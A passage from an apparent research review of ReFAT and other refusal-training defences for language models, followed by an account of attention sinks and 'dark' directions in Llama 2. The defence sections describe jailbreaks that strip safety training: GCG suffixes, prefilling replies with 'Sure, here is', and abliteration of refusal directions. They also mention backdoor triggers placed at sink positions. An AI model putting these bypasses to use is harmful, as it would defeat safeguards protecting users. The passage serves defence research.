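Under RFA, the ReFAT-trained Llama often opens in the same cheerful tone as the original model, as if about to comply, and then declines and explains why. Under GCG, it sometimes complies with harmful requests. Yu and colleagues show one suffix that made the model apologise in Italian for any offence and then supply the code it should have withheld. Another made it comply in slangy English. They suspect that the harmless requests used to compute the refusal feature were too uniform, and recommend using requests in more languages and styles. These failures also count against their claim that all jailbreaks work by suppressing the refusal feature, because the model had learned to refuse without it and still complied.

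In their ethics statement, the researchers warn that a more robust model may make people overconfident about its safety, so testers still need to attack it. They also note that an operator could use adversarial training to suppress any content it dislikes, harmful or not. The loss doesn't measure harm itself, so the method makes a model refuse whatever the developer has put in the "harmful" set.

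### Tests by other researchers

Other groups have had trouble with ReFAT, partly because it has no official code. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, left it out of a comparison of defences because they "could not reliably reproduce its reported results".

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026) wrote their own version of ReFAT for *INSEP* and obtained poor results. They studied abliteration, which permanently edits a model's weights to stop every layer from writing along the refusal direction. Anyone who downloads an open model can do this with free tools. The researchers trained eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and attacked each with four kinds of abliteration and with prefilling, which forces the model to begin its answer with a phrase such as "Sure, here is". They scored each defence by multiplying three quantities: 1 minus the average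 harm, the lowest of three measures of answer quality, and the share of the MMLU score retained. ReFAT averaged 0.391, compared with 0.469 for the undefended models, and scored lower than no defence on five of the eight models. In Gemma-2-2B, simply removing the direction produced a harm score of 0.570 after ReFAT and 0.121 without it.

A defence that makes a model easier to attack suggests a problem with the training itself. Brugere and colleagues used different data from the original, with refusals from BeaverTails and no XSTest examples. The retrained Phi-4 also complied with more borderline harmless requests than before (95.7% against 89.7%), so the fine-tuning may simply have made it more compliant. A search over settings on Qwen2.5-7B raised ReFAT's score only to 0.398, below the undefended model's 0.503. The researchers were also promoting a rival defence, INSEP, which came first.

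In *Does Representation Matching Make Refusal Harder to Ablate?*, Merchan, Mody and Vogelstein (2026) adapted ReFAT to Llama-3.2-1B. They removed one refusal direction, measured the direction again in the altered model and removed that too, repeating this until the model clearly refused fewer than 30% of harmful requests. This took 4 removals for the original model, 9 for the ReFAT model after one pass through the training data, and 12 after three passes. But the two ReFAT models also refused 23.8% and 21.2% of harmless requests, compared with 7.8% for the original. In a smaller experiment, the researchers combined the ReFAT intervention with training that keeps a model's predictions close to the original's. This brought behaviour within their limits but lowered the MMLU score by 3.68 points.

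The counts also depend on which layers the attacker searches, and they come from an attack that ignored the last fifth. Merchan and colleagues' own defence withstood 10 removals under this rule. When they searched every layer, it failed at the third removal, while the original model withstood all 20. A training method can thus move the evidence of refusal to layers that a test leaves out.

These two studies test whether ReFAT protects an open model from someone who edits its internals, and the evidence on that is mixed at best. Neither used GCG or PAIR, so the results against those attacks still rest on the original paper. Coalson and Hong failed to reproduce those results, which is a reason for caution.

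### Successors that also remove refusal directions

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the central idea of ReFAT but chooses the refusal direction differently. Its method, DeepRefusal, finds one direction before training and keeps it fixed. During training, it removes that direction at random layers and tokens, and adds examples in which the model must refuse after a harmful answer has already begun. On Llama-3-8B, attacks that removed the refusal direction succeeded 92.5% of the time against the original model and 0.2% against DeepRefusal.

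They also tried recomputing the direction during training, as ReFAT does, and the same attack then succeeded 75.8% of the time. They attribute this to the recomputed direction being unstable and often failing to control refusal. The 75.8% figure conflicts with the 10.4% that Yu and colleagues reported for RFA on the same model, although the variant was not ReFAT itself. Prefilling also succeeded against the variant 76.2% of the time, whereas refusal training with the same kind of bad beginnings, but without removing any direction, had reduced that rate to 3.0%, so something besides the choice of direction may have gone wrong.

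An attack's success can also depend on whether the attacker removes the refusal direction measured on the original model or one measured again after training. When Xie and colleagues attacked the DeepRefusal version of Llama 2, they never succeeded using the original model's direction, but they succeeded 36.9% of the time using a direction measured on the trained model. Yu and colleagues do not specify which direction they used in their RFA test, and the original one would make the test easier to pass.

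Adversarial training can make the new refusal direction easier to find. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) compared three versions of Llama 2 7B: the original, one trained with latent adversarial training (LAT), and one trained on disturbed embeddings. The researchers broke the activation differences between harmful and harmless requests into perpendicular components. They had expected LAT to spread refusal over more directions, but the top two components accounted for about 74% of the variation in the LAT model, against about 54% in the original and 49% in the embedding-trained model. After they removed each model's own refusal direction, the LAT model refused 16.9% of harmful requests, the original 20.4% and the embedding-trained model 38.1%. The gap between the LAT model and the original is within the margin of error,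 but LAT offered no protection here. The study did not test ReFAT, which might behave differently because it removes the refusal direction during training.

Coalson and Hong tried to prevent refusal from depending on any single direction. They found a refusal direction, trained the model to refuse without it, then found the next direction and trained with both removed, continuing for ten rounds. In Llama-3-8B, removing all ten directions afterwards raised ASR from 0 to only 1%. When each round removed only the latest direction, which is closer to ReFAT, removing all ten afterwards raised ASR to 97%. Across five models and six prompt attacks, their method had an average ASR of 1.6%, against 2.1% for LAT, 3.3% for DeepRefusal and 4.5% for CAT. The difference from LAT was not statistically significant, though their models complied with more harmless requests. These results suggest that training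 against one direction at a time, as ReFAT does, leaves a model with too few independent ways to refuse.

### Other work on internal directions

In three further papers from 2025, Cancedda and his co-authors looked for a direction behind a behaviour and then used it to change the model. In *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, Ji, Yu and colleagues found that a single direction governs how unsure a model sounds. This correlates only moderately with how unsure the model is, which they judged by whether its answers to the same question varied in meaning. Adjusting the direction while the model ran reduced confident false answers to short questions by roughly 30%.

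*LUNAR*, by Shen, Qiu and colleagues, is about unlearning, which means removing particular knowledge, such as private information, from a trained model. Their method redirects the model's activations for the unwanted material towards those it normally has when it says it cannot answer. On a combined measure of forgetting and remaining usefulness, the method scored 2.9 to 11.7 times better than earlier ones.

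CASAL, a method by Yang, Qiu and colleagues, trains part of a single layer to reproduce the effect of steering a model along a direction that separates questions it can answer from questions it cannot. The trained model then declines questions it cannot answer. Like a ReFAT model, it needs no intervention as it runs. CASAL reduced false answers by 30 to 40% on several sets of short questions.

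## Dark signals and attention sinks in Llama 2

In *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks*, Cancedda (2024) used the model's vocabulary to rank the directions of the residual stream by how strongly they affect the scores for the next token. Researchers find refusal features differently, by comparing a model's activations on two sets of requests. Cancedda then studied the directions that hardly affect the scores and found that Llama 2 uses them mainly to let attention heads do nothing.

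### What the logit lens misses

The unembedding matrix, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, converts a model's last activation into scores, called logits, for the next token. The logit lens, which a writer known as Nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the same conversion to activations from earlier layers. If the highest scores at a middle layer belong to "Paris" and "France", the model is probably computing an answer about France.

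This method can miss information that later layers use but that has little direct effect on the scores. To look for such information, Cancedda applied singular value decomposition to the unembedding matrix W. This standard technique finds a set of perpendicular directions v₁, v₂, … in the residual stream, the singular vectors, and a singular value σ for each. For an activation h, the list of scores Wh has the squared length

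|Wh|² = σ₁²(v₁ · h)² + σ₂²(v₂ · h)² + …

A direction with a small singular value contributes little to the scores even if the activation extends far along it. Suppose two directions have singular values of 10 and 0.1. An activation of (1, 50) extends fifty times as far along the second direction as along the first, but it contributes a vector of length 10 through the first and one of length 5 through the second.

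The residual stream of Llama 2 13B has 5,120 dimensions and so 5,120 singular vectors. Cancedda ranked them by singular value and split them into 20 bands of 256. He called the last band "dark", by analogy with dark matter, which interacts with light only indirectly. A dark signal is the part of an activation that lies in this band. It can still change the next token by influencing later layers.

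### From long-range memory to attention sinks

Cancedda suspected that models use the dark directions to carry information over long stretches of text without disturbing the choice of the next word. Some attention heads and feedforward components in Llama 2 do write mostly into these directions. But these components might be useless, and training might have diverted their output to where it does little harm.

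To find out, he built spectral filters, which delete chosen bands from an activation while the model runs. He measured the loss, here the average of −log p for the actual next token, on 405 English prompts. If dark signals were waste, deleting them would hardly raise the loss. In the 13B model it raised the loss sharply. When Cancedda filtered the output of the feedforward part in layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let the last 5% of directions through. (He numbers layers from 0, so layer 3 is the fourth.)

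The dark signals could still have been a form of memory, so Cancedda tried swapping them between texts. He replaced part of each token's activation with the same part from the token at the same position in another text, instead of deleting it. This changed every token except the first. Llama 2 starts every text with the same special marker, which cannot attend to anything after it, so its activations are identical in all texts. If the dark signals of the other tokens held information about their own text, swapping them should have made predictions much worse. But the sharp effect of the last 5% disappeared, and it returned when Cancedda filtered only the first token.

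These two experiments are good evidence that the large effect comes from the first token. They are weaker evidence against the memory hypothesis, because the prompts averaged only 33 tokens and so gave the model little long-range information to carry.

### How the sink works

In 2023, Guangxuan Xiao and colleagues reported that language models give the first token a disproportionate share of attention, regardless of the token's meaning. They called this an attention sink. Performance dropped abruptly once the first tokens fell outside the text that a model could attend to.

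The cause they proposed lies in how a head distributes its attention. It computes a score zₛ for each token s that it can attend to, and a function called softmax converts the scores into weights:

aₛ = exp(zₛ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

The weights aₛ are always positive and sum to one. If cₛ is the vector that the head would copy from token s at full weight, the head adds a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + … to the residual stream. A head that specialises in computer code may have nothing useful to add to an English sentence, but it cannot set all its weights to zero.

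Cancedda worked out how Llama 2 13B gets around this:

1. In layer 3, the feedforward part adds a very large and almost entirely dark vector to the first token.
2. In later layers, heads with nothing to contribute give nearly all their attention to that token.
3. The vectors they copy from it are much smaller than those from other tokens, and darker, so the heads add almost nothing.
4. In the last few layers, the model erases the large vector and replaces it with a prediction of how texts begin.

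Suppose a head can attend to three tokens, and the vectors it would copy from them have lengths of 0.1, 10 and 10. With equal attention, it adds a vector of length at most (0.1 + 10 + 10) / 3, or about 6.7. With attention weights of 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, the length is at most 0.096 + 0.2 + 0.2, or about 0.5.

In Llama 2 7B, the feedforward part of layer 1 writes the large vector, while the 70B model builds it in two steps, at layers 2 and 8. Cancedda also ranked directions by the token embedding matrix. The large vector is dark by this ranking too in the 7B model, but not in the 70B model.

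Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, confirmed the location using a different method. They looked for massive activations, values in a few coordinates that exceed the normal range by several orders of magnitude. These came from the same feedforward parts that Cancedda identified in the 7B and 13B models. In the 13B model, a feedforward part and an attention part near the end then cancelled them, as in his fourth step.

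### Filtering everything but the sink

If most of the damage comes from losing the sink, a model should tolerate a filter that preserves the sink. Cancedda tested this by keeping the dark band and deleting the bands just before it. With 25% of the directions deleted after layer 12, the loss of the 13B model rose from 2.47 to 2.74. This rise is small compared with the effect of removing the sink, but it lowers the typical probability of the correct token by about 24%. Cancedda suggested that the result might help compress models by removing unneeded directions.

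The models' text also differed. Cancedda deleted 10% of the directions after layer 3 and gave the 13B model a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska. The model continued with a fluent passage about the bears when he preserved the sink, but produced strings of single letters and numbers when he removed the dark directions. He thought that heads without a sink might copy too much from earlier tokens, which would explain the repetition. But deleting random directions at the same layer also made the model repeat itself, so repetition alone doesn't show that a sink has failed. The effect of deleting directions at later layers is better evidence. The model began to recover from random deletion when Cancedda moved the filter to layer 4, whereas removing the dark directions still produced nonsense at layer 10.

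### Why the first token becomes the sink

Cancedda identified what writes the large vector but not why the first token receives it. In *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026), Li, Jiang and colleagues found that the first token receives it because that token can attend only to itself. Later tokens receive an average over several tokens, which makes their activations vary less. In Llama 2 7B, one neuron in the feedforward part of layer 1 responds strongly to the unaveraged first token and writes a huge value into a few coordinates.

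Li and colleagues tested this by preventing the token at position 10 from attending to earlier tokens, which turned it into a new sink. Increasing the difference between its attention output and the average also created a sink, but simply making the output larger did not.

Sun and colleagues explained how the huge values attract attention. Before each attention layer, the model rescales every activation vector to a standard length, so a few huge coordinates make the rest negligible. The resulting vector is almost the same whatever the text, and many heads give it high scores by default. More than 98% of the vocabulary triggers massive activations when placed first, so the special marker is not essential.

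In *What are you sinking?*, Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2025) instead interpret sinks as fixed reference points from which a model orients its other representations. They agree that softmax creates pressure to concentrate attention, but attribute the choice of the first token to positional encoding, which a model uses to track word order. Llama rotates vectors by an amount that depends on their position, and the first token gets no rotation. The sink that Li and colleagues created at position 10 shows that a token can become a sink without this advantage, but doesn't rule out that sinks also serve as reference points.

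Other models produce sinks in other ways, as Cancedda had warned they might. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, found that the sink in the smallest GPT-2 depends on learned position vectors and on constants added when computing attention scores, neither of which Llama 2 has. When they gave the first token the position vector of the second, its average share of attention fell from 56.3% to 1.7%. Deleting the token's own embedding left the share at 56.1%. In diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps, sinks change position, and *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports that masking the main ones causes only minor losses.

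Attention sinks can form without the large vector, even in models built like Llama. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different forms of normalisation, the rescaling step. One form, which treats each coordinate separately, reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 153. Sinks still became more common, rising from 46% to 61% by the researchers' measure, and the model predicted text just as well.

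The timing can differ too. Yang and Song's *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) found that in Qwen3, sinks formed at layer 3 for 10 prompts and at layer 7 for 40, while the extreme activation appeared at layer 6 for both groups. For the first group, the sink formed before the activation that supposedly causes it. Cancedda's sequence therefore describes how Llama 2 forms a sink, but other models can form one without a huge vector.

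### Extra sinks

Some tokens later in a text also receive steady attention, which appears as bright bars in a plot of attention weights. Cancedda suspected that these tokens serve as additional sinks. He looked for tokens whose attention from later tokens had an average above 0.018 and a variance below 0.01. In the 13B model, about 3% of token-layer combinations (12,236 of 404,748) met both conditions. From around layer 13, the activations of these tokens were much darker than average. The contrast was even stronger in the 7B and 70B models.

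Cancedda's evidence that these tokens are attention sinks changed between versions of the paper. In the February 2024 preprint, he compared their activations with the first token's and found almost no similarity, which he said neither confirmed nor refuted the idea. For the conference version, he compared their keys, the vectors that heads use to compute attention scores, and found that they resembled the first token's keys. He concluded that the tokens probably act as sinks.

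Keys are the better measure of whether a token attracts attention in the same way. But Cancedda selected the tokens because they attract attention, so some similarity was to be expected. The comparison also leaves out the other half of his explanation, that heads copy almost nothing from a sink.

In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) found that some sinks in image models let a head do nothing, while others broadcast the same information to many positions. The two kinds look alike in a plot of attention weights, but the vector that heads copy from the sink is less than a fifth of the usual length in the first kind and of normal length in the second. Cancedda's measurements put Llama 2's first token in the do-nothing group. Measuring the same vector for his extra tokens could settle whether they belong there too.

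Wong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe extra sinks in *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* that are probably different from Cancedda's. Theirs appear in middle layers, last for 2 to 22 layers and are weaker than the first-token sink. Particular feedforward parts create them, as in Cancedda's account, but their activations point in nearly the same direction as the first token's, with a cosine above 0.95, whereas the cosine for Cancedda's sinks was near zero. Wong and colleagues found them mainly in the Qwen family. In the chat version of Llama 2 7B, the only extra sinks they found were the ordinary kind, which form at the same layer as the first token's and last as long.

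### Models that can switch a head off

If sinks exist because attention weights must sum to one, models without that constraint should have less need of them. Cancedda mentioned one such design, "off-by-one" softmax, which adds 1 to the bottom of the formula:

aₛ = exp(zₛ) / (1 + exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

If all three tokens in the earlier example have a score of −5, ordinary softmax still gives each a weight of one third. With the extra 1, the weights sum to about 0.02, and the head adds at most 0.13 instead of 6.7. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models use a version in which each head learns its own value to replace the 1, as *Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) explains.

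A gate can also switch off a head by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the current activation. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that gates specific to each head greatly reduce attention to the first token. According to *Attention Sinks as Spectral Spikes* (2026), the most effective form cut it from 46.7% to 4.8%. Sun and colleagues also found that gates removed sinks with little effect on prediction quality. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) proves that adding a learned term to softmax has the same effect as multiplying ordinary attention by a gate, whose value in the example would be 0.02.

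The success of gates strongly supports the do-nothing explanation, since models mostly stop using sinks once they have another way to turn a head off. GPT-OSS is a partial exception. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) found that the model still has first-token sinks, especially in its middle layers. The proposed reason is that heads sometimes need to add a small constant vector, which they can copy from the first token but not from the learned term. If so, the little that heads copy from a sink may be useful. In image models, Fesser and colleagues found that gates removed the do-nothing sinks but increased the broadcasting ones.

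### Sinks and safety

Cancedda studied only Llama 2 models that had not undergone instruction or safety training, so his experiments don't measure refusal. The paper is linked to safety by its motivation. He writes that understanding how transformers work is important for finding ways to make them safer.

The clearest later link concerns harmful fine-tuning. Many companies let customers fine-tune a model on their own data, and a few harmful examples can undo its safety training. In *Surgery*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared how much attention each head gives to the sink when the model processes harmful requests with harmful answers and harmful requests with refusals. The difference is positive for some heads and negative for others. In one experiment, the number of heads with a positive difference grew from 553 to 580 as the share of harmful training data rose from zero to half.

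Switching off positive heads made the model less harmful, according to the chart's caption and the argument based on it, although the opposite result appears in one sentence of the paper. Liu and colleagues then added a penalty for positive differences during fine-tuning. On average, their measure of harmful answers was 5.46% lower than with the strongest of six earlier defences and 11.42% lower than with the weakest.

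These results show that sink attention can help to track and limit harmful fine-tuning, but they don't show that sinks control refusal. Switching off a head removes everything it does, not just its use of the sink. A head may also attend less to the sink in one kind of answer just because it has more to do there.

*Surgery* also cites work in which attackers placed the triggers for hidden harmful behaviour at sink positions. *Heads of Security* (2026) uses learned gates on attention to defend against prompt injection, in which text that a model reads contains malicious instructions. For GPT-OSS, the method also gates the learned softmax term, but only so that the gates don't change the model's behaviour when training begins.

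None of these safety studies uses Cancedda's division into bands. No one appears to have published measurements of how much of the refusal feature lies in the dark directions, or of whether filtering them out changes what a model refuses.
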